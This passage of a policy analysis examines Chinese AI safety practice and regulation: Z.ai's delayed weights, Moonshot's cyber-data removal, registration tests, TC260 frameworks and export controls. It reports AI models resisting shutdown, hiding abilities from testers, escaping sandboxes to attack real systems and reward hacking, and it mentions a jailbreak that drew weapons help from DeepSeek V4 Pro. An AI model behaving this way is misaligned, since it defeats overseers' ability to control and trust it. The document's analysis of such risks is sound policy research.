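Z.ai had at least three other motives for the delay. One was publicity, since Z.ai published the model's cyber scores along with its warning. Lambert writes that public benchmark results very directly affect the company's share price. If Z.ai hoped to excite investors with the announcement, it did not succeed that day.

Another possible explanation is that Z.ai expected new rules. Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions on advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report of 7 July. The Trivium China Podcast named Zhipu (Z.ai), Alibaba and ByteDance as the companies involved. Z.ai therefore had good reason to show officials, five weeks later, that it could manage the release of a risky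 model by itself.

American pressure may have mattered too. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table", Lawfare reported. Holding back weights would not have addressed an accusation of copying. But looking responsible could still help a Chinese company that feared sanctions. By August the Trump administration also seemed to be considering rules for open models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills on 17 August, but Z.ai had already announced the delay by then.

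The delay has value whichever of these motives was behind it. Even if Z.ai delayed because it expected regulation, it still gave something up. But in that case, it would probably stop doing so once the threat of regulation went away.

### Moonshot's less capable hacker

Moonshot's case is in some ways stronger, because the company changed the model itself. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding tasks. It said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

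Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot increased post-training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81.0%.

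The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeds four times out of five and is better at this than Kimi K3. Moonshot slowed the growth of the model's hacking skill but didn't reverse it. The figures come from Moonshot's own test, but few developers anywhere have published results for the same model with and without a safety measure.

Removing the cyber data probably cost Moonshot little money. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot could evidently still sell the model to programmers. The removal did make the model less useful to companies that want to find flaws in their own software, and training a second version for comparison must have used some computing power. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its paid services on the first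 day and promised the weights by 4 November, the same eleven-day gap as for Kimi K3.

Like DeepSeek's release tiers, Moonshot's principle depends on what competitors do. Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro is acceptable because it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. As closed models improve, Moonshot can release models that are increasingly good at hacking without breaking its own rule. The comparison also leaves out the extra risk of open weights.

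Export rules may also have influenced Moonshot. China had published draft controls on AI hacking tools only the week before, and Moonshot probably needed longer than that to retrain and test the model. The draft itself is therefore unlikely to have prompted the change, but the talks reported in July could have.

### Safety staff and research

ByteDance has made the most visible investment in safety staff. On 13 October 2026, the Chinese news site The Paper reported an internal email announcing a Model-Alignment & Preparedness department at Seed, ByteDance's AI research lab. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) summarises the email. Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. Its work includes running safety evaluations, alignment training, keeping agents within their authorised limits, and addressing chemical,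 biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Seed also plans to work more with independent evaluators.

Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) calls ByteDance's new unit the first such department at a Chinese frontier lab. It is less clear how many people the unit will add to safety work. The existing Responsible AI team and some employees from the Chat team are moving into it, which reorganises safety work more than it expands it. ByteDance is also recruiting ten researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), and promises long-term investment. By comparison, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work in 2026.

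In August, ByteDance had reportedly set up another department, for AI data and safety. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit that grew out of a data team and mostly collects, generates and cleans training data, so counting it as a second safety effort would be misleading.

DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a good score by cheating on its task. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered the company's methods on 15 October 2026. The work is a rare public sign of a Chinese developer addressing what a model learns during training. DeepSeek would have reason to do it even without safety concerns, because customers don't want a coding agent that fakes its results. There appears to be no public figure for how many staff or how much computing power DeepSeek used.

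No leading Chinese developer is known to publish a safety budget or the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Western developers disclose little more, so nobody can tell from public figures how much the two sides' safety spending differs.

### Compared with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview is the natural Western comparison, because the company was worried about the same skill.

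| | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer held back | The weights | Some hacking skill | The model itself |
| For how long | 14 days | Permanently, in this model | About two months, until a public version |
| Sales in the meantime | Coding subscribers, according to Lambert | Open to all customers | Selected partners only |
| Weights | Public since 28 August 2026 | Promised by 4 November 2026 | Private |

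Anthropic gave up far more sales than Z.ai did, and defenders benefited more from the wait. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's limits were temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for writing exploits.

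The last row of the table is less of a sacrifice than it looks, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and keeping the weights private suits its business. Z.ai and Moonshot attract users partly by giving their weights away, so they would lose more than Anthropic does by withholding them. To be as cautious as Anthropic, Z.ai would have had to keep GLM-5.3 off its coding plan until about mid-October and then withhold the weights entirely.

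## What does the Chinese government make developers do?

As far as the public record shows, no Chinese law made Z.ai delay GLM-5.3, and none would have stopped it from publishing the weights on the first day. Chinese developers face more binding AI rules than American developers do, but most of these rules govern what public AI services show their users. The government has so far relied mainly on advice and warnings to address biological weapons, AI-driven cyberattacks and loss of control.

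### Registering a chatbot

Before a company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public it has to make two filings, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide. It files its algorithms with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the chatbot itself with the CAC's provincial office. The provincial filing includes a security assessment. TC260 published the tests for it in February 2024, in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*:

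- Training data. Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- Answers. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. At least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable.
- Refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should not answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.
- Unnecessary refusals. The company writes another 500 or more questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system. The model may refuse at most 5% of those sampled.

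Eight of the 31 risks fall under violating "core socialist values". They include inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the country's image and promoting separatism, as well as violence and obscenity. Nine more concern discrimination, and the other 14 cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and inaccurate answers. The refusal questions have to cover only the values and discrimination risks, so values risks make up almost half the subjects a model must learn to refuse. The 31 risks do not include help with biological weapons or loss of control. China's first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, also concentrated on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

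Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what registration costs. The tests should be cheap, because even at a minute per answer, staff would finish all 3,000 questions in 50 hours. Screening the training data probably costs more, and so does waiting for approval, which took some early applicants several months.

The government has also backed away from a rule that would have burdened developers far more. After ChatGPT appeared, officials drafted a regulation requiring all training data to comply with the state's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". Early Chinese models relied on open models such as Meta's Llama, which was trained on websites like Reddit and Wikipedia that contain material censored in China. The rule would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, but it never took effect. Even on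 political content, one of the Communist Party's main concerns, regulators seem to have backed down when a rule threatened to slow developers.

Registration applies only to services for the public in China. The 2023 regulation on generative AI does not cover research, internal use or services offered only abroad. If a company breaks the rules, the regulator can warn it, order it to correct the problem or suspend its service, and other laws provide for fines.

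The CAC enforces its rules. On 16 September 2025 it published ten enforcement cases, one of which involved a technology company in Zhejiang and a required safety assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*. In spring 2026 it announced a four-month campaign against abuses of AI applications, its second in two years. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that the 2026 campaign also covers security threats from AI agents.

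The government is still adding binding rules of this type. In 2026 it finalised rules for AI companions that ban AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Providers must give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use. They must also carry out a security assessment when they launch a service, when they make a major technical change, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*. Regulators could use similar triggers for frontier models, such as by requiring a new assessment whenever a model's cyber skills rise sharply.

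Content control and protection against severe risks use some of the same tools. A company that already filters political questions can add questions about pathogens to the filter. But passing the registration tests is weak evidence that a model's other safeguards work. DeepSeek offers V4 Pro to the Chinese public, so it presumably registered the service. Yet when FAR.AI's testers used a jailbreak, the model complied with nearly every request about weapons and terrorism.

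### The status of the measures on severe risks

Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, sorts Chinese AI policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. What the state has published on severe risks lies almost entirely towards the voluntary end:

| Measure | Date | Is it binding? | Whom does it cover? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | No | Developers, service providers and users | Nothing |
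| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Yes, but it sets no detailed duties | No particular group of companies | Nothing specific |
| Internet regulator's warning | 1 September 2026 | No | No one in particular | Nothing |
| Comprehensive AI law | On the legislative plans for 2025 and 2026 | No official draft exists | Undecided | Undecided |

### Three versions of the safety framework

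TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is the most detailed of these documents. Version 1.0, from 2024, introduced the idea of grading AI systems. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 set out five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious", based on a system's purpose, intelligence and scale of use. Version 2.0 also dealt with weapons knowledge, loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it was not binding but could preview technical standards, and possibly regulations.

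TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, TC260 warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement (helping to make itself more capable) and could develop beyond what people can foresee or control. The committee describes models that refused to shut down, concealed their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It calls for humans to keep control of AI at all times and for work on common rules for catastrophic risks.

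The passage that mentions catastrophic risks also makes promoting AI innovation and development the first priority. The same sentence gives development and safety equal weight, so the wording is less one-sided than it sounds out of context. Still, TC260 also asks for a tolerant attitude towards AI development and room for companies to make and correct mistakes. Companies helped to write the framework, and they can ignore everything it says about loss of control without breaking the law.

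Framework 3.0 matters more if TC260 turns it into standards that regulators enforce, as they do with the registration tests. On 20 March 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But the priorities that TC260 published on 4 April were closer to everyday problems, including agent safety, safety guardrails, data protection and AI that imitates people. They did not name biological weapons or loss of control. TC260's later 90-page report on agents similarly concentrates on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, although it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

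### The regulator's warning of September 2026

Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, listed five AI risks at a press conference on 1 September 2026. Wang warned that a risk of "extreme" loss of control had begun to appear, and cited incidents at several technology giants in which AI agents escaped their sandboxes during safety tests and attacked real systems outside. Western developers had disclosed such incidents in the preceding weeks, so their disclosures seem to have influenced how a Chinese regulator describes the risk.

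Wang also raised biology, but much more mildly. In a point that also covered illegal content and job losses, Wang said that AI makes it easier to enter ethically sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, which could lead to breaches of research ethics. In the headline of its September brief, Concordia AI fairly described the warning as flagging both loss of control and biological risks, but Wang did not mention weapons. This could affect any later rule, because a regulator concerned about research ethics might require a laboratory to get its experiments approved, while one concerned about weapons would also require the developer to test the model and restrict what it will explain.

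The last risk on Wang's list was "technological hegemony". Wang accused certain countries of using export controls to build barriers in the supply chain, and of producing false test reports on AI models to discredit other countries' technology. Wang named no one, but may well have meant CAISI's critical reports on Chinese models. If the CAC regards such reports as a threat, it is unlikely to accept American testing as proof of how safe a Chinese model is.

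Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that safety and security are generally the same word in Mandarin. A Chinese official who promises to strengthen AI "safety" may therefore mean censorship, cybersecurity, securing the supply of chips or preventing loss of control of AI, so the promise alone is weak evidence of spending on any one of them.

### The Cybersecurity Law and a possible AI law

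China's revised Cybersecurity Law has included a clause on AI since January 2026. The clause sets no detailed duties for companies, but it writes AI governance into law and gives regulators a legal basis for later rules, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the clause as a sign of continued attention from policymakers.

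A comprehensive AI law could create real duties for developers. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft. Legal scholars have written several unofficial ones. One group, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a dedicated AI regulator, special duties for developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and licences for high-risk AI activities. In early 2026 the group outlined a revision that would require developers to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" and take technical measures against disasters caused by loss of control. Concordia AI reports that a rival group at the China University of Political Science and Law called for similar safeguards at about the same time, and that some experts now contribute to both efforts.

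Scholars' drafts are a poor guide to what the state will enact. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that the government has become much more cautious about AI rules and that academic debate seems to have little influence on policy. It argues that the CAC has avoided rushing into new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and has instead used TC260's framework to exert influence. The AI companion rules show that this caution has limits, at least where the risks are to users' emotions.

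China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could apply to training, which registration does not cover.

### The Qiushi essay and official views of loss of control

In the same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk so far in such an authoritative outlet.

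A report released in late 2025 at the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises, had already warned of risks to "even human survival". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the report, under the joint leadership of Yi Zeng and a Cambridge researcher. Within about a year, a similar warning had appeared in a journal that explains the Party's thinking to its own officials. Officials who favour stricter rules can cite the essay, but it does not order anyone to write them.

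Other parts of the state appear less worried. The think tank CAICT has ranked loss of control as only a medium-low priority, and its testing record fits that ranking. In 2025 its published results shrank to two subjects, false statements by models and the security of coding models. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. Concordia AI says it remains unclear when CAICT will test for the full range of frontier risks. CAICT's ranking does not bind the CAC or the Party leadership, but CAICT helps decide what Chinese companies spend their testing budgets on, because it drafts the industry's commitments and runs its own tests.

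### Open weights as a test of willingness

Limits on open weights would be better evidence than any of these statements that China will give up something it values for safety. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains what China gains from open releases. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models at their own expense, which helps because China is short of computing power. DeepSeek's Liang told investors in May that it had only 5% as much as the United States. Open releases also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their chips to the models, and they attract foreign users. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, and in 2025 downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones.

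Companies also have commercial reasons to publish their weights. A product director at Z.ai said that a Chinese company has to do so to enter the American market, because people there "just don't accept your API", meaning paid access through the company's own servers.

Open weights also serve the state's idea of security. Banks, ministries and the armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. Some of the strongest Chinese arguments for openness are therefore about security, in the sense of who controls the model rather than what it might help an attacker do.

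China's TC260 committee acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users can strip the safeguards from open models. It also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to check their safety rules.

Several Chinese scholars have proposed a system of tiers to deal with the risks of open weights. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three:

- Companies would only have to register basic, general-purpose open-source technology.
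- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and fall under export controls.
- Companies would not, in principle, publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, goes further on weapons and would ban the release of model weights that could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. This ban would have applied to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and probably to most capable coding models.

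When the Ministry of Commerce discussed export restrictions with AI companies in the early summer of 2026, officials suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. That suggests they were worried about losing technology to foreigners at least as much as about misuse. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described options from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and stressed that officials had decided nothing. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported on 8 July that policy analysts had warned that regulation might soon change.

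President Xi's speech in Shanghai nine days later did not settle the matter. Webster disagrees with the many people who took Xi's call to encourage open source as a decision in favour of open weights. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to China's 2017 AI plan, when it could not have referred to the weights of today's chatbots, and Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability". Xi also asked for better measures against loss of control, although Sheehan notes that "control" here means more than preventing an AI system from going rogue. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

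### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

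ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Existing Chinese law punishes unlicensed exports of restricted technology with fines and, in serious cases, prosecution. The draft therefore has more legal weight than TC260's framework, but it applies to developers only when they export technology, and it does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

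The effect on open-weight models depends on how officials apply the exemption. Anyone in the world can download weights posted on a public site, so the government cannot allow publication at home and forbid it abroad. If officials count the first publication of a new model as an export, the ministry could keep the weights private by refusing a licence. If they instead treat publication as enough to qualify for the exemption, a developer could avoid the controls by releasing the model.

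Concordia AI described the controls as "not the end of open weight" in the title of its October brief. The controls are also much looser than Chen's proposal, which would have companies generally keep the most sensitive technology closed. So far, the draft is disappointing as a test of whether Beijing will give up an advantage for safety, because the government identified the right place to intervene but largely exempted the most concerning releases.

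The Chinese government may tighten the rules later. On 1 October, two weeks before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If he is right, how long the restriction lasts will depend partly on the government's reason for it. The government may drop a restriction meant to keep models from foreign competitors when China takes the lead or needs new customers, but if it is worried about what attackers could do with the models, it has reason to keep them closed for as long as the danger lasts.

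### Could Beijing impose safety rules quickly?

The Chinese government can act fast. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Webster has no doubt that it could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal means or otherwise. He infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The same inference applies to GLM-5.3, since no official is known to have objected during the two weeks before Z.ai published the weights.

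Officials may have had good reason for this. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of today's largest models changes little, since few people have the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States already has better models. This argument is reasonable for Kimi K3 but much weaker for GLM-5.3-Flash, which many more people can run. Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could change the government's mind. He thinks political dissent is much less likely to do so, because the state already watches Chinese online platforms closely.

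Lack of expertise is probably not the main reason for slow progress on safety rules, though it is a plausible one. China had decades of practice at censorship before it regulated chatbots. Officials could list forbidden subjects, and ordinary staff could judge the answers. By contrast, it takes biologists to test whether a model would help a novice grow a pathogen, and AI researchers to find out whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. But Concordia AI has already run such tests for DeepSeek, and the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory now leads TC260's work on AI safety standards. The government could draw on these people if it made testing compulsory.

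The government's willingness to regulate is the larger obstacle, and it can change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese policy has swung between growth and control since 2017, depending on how the leadership sees the country's technological position and its economy. If that pattern holds, the government would be more willing to regulate AI when it felt secure about China's position in the technology, while tighter American chip controls or a weak economy would push it back towards growth. Western policy could then affect Chinese safety rules even without an agreement.

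*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that binding rules would be in Beijing's own interest, because an AI catastrophe would hurt Chinese people and their rulers, and because a domestic law at least as strong as SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI, would make China's appeals for international cooperation more credible. It says American leaders have little reason to take those appeals seriously while every Chinese frontier company has worse safety and transparency practices than xAI. That comparison is out of date, since Z.ai and Alibaba scored above xAI in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, but the point about credibility still holds. A binding rule that slowed Chinese companies down would be much harder to dismiss as rhetoric than the Qiushi essay.

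The quickest way to write such a rule would be to add severe risks to the registration tests. TC260 could require a few hundred questions about pathogens and malware and set a minimum refusal rate, and companies would probably comply within months. But this would be a fairly weak safeguard. V4 Pro refused every direct request in FAR.AI's tests and would have passed. The rule also would not have applied when MiniMax's M4 escaped from its sandbox, because the model was still in training and testing and the registration rules do not cover research. To deal with loss of control, Chinese regulators would have to regulate what companies do before they offer a model to the public.

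## Do China's safety association and scientific dialogues change what developers do?

Many of the Chinese experts who worry most about loss of control belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but the association has no known power to inspect models. Its members have got some of their ideas into official guidance. The clearest effect on a company came in December 2026, when DeepSeek took categories of red lines for its new policy from a framework that one member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had written with Concordia AI.

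### CnAISDA and its Western counterparts

CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Eight institutions founded it: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

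The association's leading figures are well connected in science and government (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Yi Zeng has warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction from AI. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has spoken for the association in public, although its website did not list her.

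The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris calls for scientific agreement on red lines, "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, and a global ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". That last aim is hard to reconcile with open weights, which no one can recall once released. But Fu Ying defended open-source models that month, arguing that although they may be easier to misuse, their transparency helps people find problems.

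Fu said the association had government support. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Huo Fupeng became the first official to confirm this publicly. Huo heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

The British institute, AISI, had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, according to Singer and colleagues. They found no sign that CnAISDA had staff, research teams or a budget of its own. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test frontier models, as they did with Kimi K3. They depend partly on developers' cooperation, since the American programme for testing models before release is voluntary. CnAISDA itself does not test models, though some of its members do. One of them, CAICT, invites companies to register for its tests, according to Ding in *ChinAI #351*, so a developer that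 expects a bad result can presumably choose not to register.

In October 2025, AI Frontiers described CnAISDA as mainly a platform for engaging with foreigners. Its agenda has since become more technical. At a closed workshop it organised in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, speakers presented safety benchmarks, automated tests for frontier models and a "maturity model" for grading safety capability. According to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, the association says it will advance research on safety evaluation and promote standards, as well as represent China abroad. But the speakers came from its member institutions, and there is still no public sign that it has staff or a budget.

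In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo thinks China is dividing AI safety work among laboratories, universities and standards bodies, as it has done with other strategic technologies, and that foreign observers were wrong to look for a single institute. He considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable evaluator among these. However, the laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval, or that it has legal authority to demand access to a company's model before release, so a developer could apparently refuse access without breaking any rule.

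### The Shanghai framework and Chinese safety research

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It guides developers of general-purpose models through identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing models against them, reducing the risks and assigning responsibility for them. Its thresholds, which are either early warning indicators or red lines, cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, AI that conducts AI research without control, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

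The two organisations also tested 18 leading Chinese and foreign models for signs that any had crossed these lines. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw the laboratory's methods and choice of risks as moving closer to British and American practice. Using similar tests makes it easier for researchers on both sides to compare results, which is useful groundwork for reciprocity even though no developer has to follow the framework.

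Chinese safety research had begun to grow by 2023, when scientists were publishing surveys of alignment methods, as well as benchmarks that covered weapons and cyberattacks. In an undated overview, Concordia AI found strong work on making models resist attack and more attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse. Work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, appeared more limited.

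Much of this research comes from universities and state-backed institutes, but some authors work at companies that build models. Researchers from Ant Group, the payments company, worked with Tsinghua on a security framework for OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026. DeepSeek's own researchers did its work on reward hacking. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains the InternLM models, so its safety researchers have a model to experiment on. These authors are the best placed to change how a company works, but a company's name on an academic paper doesn't prove that the company uses the method in its products.

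Research on training is especially relevant because outsiders know little about what developers do at that stage. The laboratory's SafeWork-R1 project uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about safety. In July 2026 the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a plan for testing models and agents continually throughout their development. To do this at DeepSeek or Alibaba, his staff would need access to unfinished models and to data on the models' internal activity. Neither company is known to have granted such access.

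In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Its monitoring covers developers around the world, so the finding is not specific to China. It suggests that developers had made the least progress on the risk that most concerns many of these scientists.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists and policy experts, mainly from China and the West. Yao started them in October 2023 with the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Participants have met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Their requests have become much more specific.

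The Oxford statement of 2023 called for "coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance". By June 2025 the group had issued three statements warning of existential risks from rogue AI or malicious use. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked developers for assurance that their systems were safe, and called for investment in AI that is safe by design and for global red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify. They warned that some systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control.

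The London statement of April 2026 concentrated on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text, which includes these requests:

- Governments and developers should agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where warranted, a delay. They should write these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".
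- Developers should give trusted defenders early access to models with advanced cyber skills.
- Developers of open-weight frontier models should filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the data used in pretraining.
- The United States, China and other leading countries should each build the capacity to test models for cyber and biological risks.

These measures would slow developers down, reduce their sales and make their models somewhat less useful. Most of the people who signed the statements would not bear these losses. Among the signatories in Shanghai, Concordia AI names only one from a Chinese AI company, StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo. His signature did not bind StepFun, which has not signed the Seoul commitments.

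No Chinese company or ministry is known to have adopted a request from the dialogues and credited them for it, but some later decisions resemble those requests. Four months after the London meeting, Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks. In October, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, much as the scientists had proposed for biology.

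Early access and data filtering both have other plausible explanations. Z.ai could easily have taken the idea of early access from Anthropic, which had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in the same month as the London meeting. TC260 had already recommended excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training in September 2025, seven months before the London statement. No government has acted on the request for a legal compact, which is a better test of the dialogues' influence because companies would not adopt one for commercial reasons.

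### The International AI Safety Report

Chinese experts also help write the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on advanced AI's capabilities and risks. The British government asked Bengio to lead the project after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, Yi Zeng sat on the expert advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI joined the writing team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again lists Ng as a contributor.

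There is no documented case of the report changing a Chinese rule or a company's practice. Its most likely contribution is to give Chinese and Western experts a shared account of the evidence to use when advising their governments.

### Experts in the drafting room

Chinese experts have most clearly influenced official texts by helping to produce them. In 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms, issued by an advisory body that Xue Lan chaired, which called for AI to remain under human control at all times. The first IDAIS meeting came two years later, so the international dialogues did not introduce the idea to Chinese officials.

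The second version of TC260's safety framework followed in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that its acknowledgements name leading research laboratories and universities, along with Alibaba and Huawei. An appendix lists human control as its first principle, and the text suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explained the framework on the internet regulator's website. He described its purpose as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

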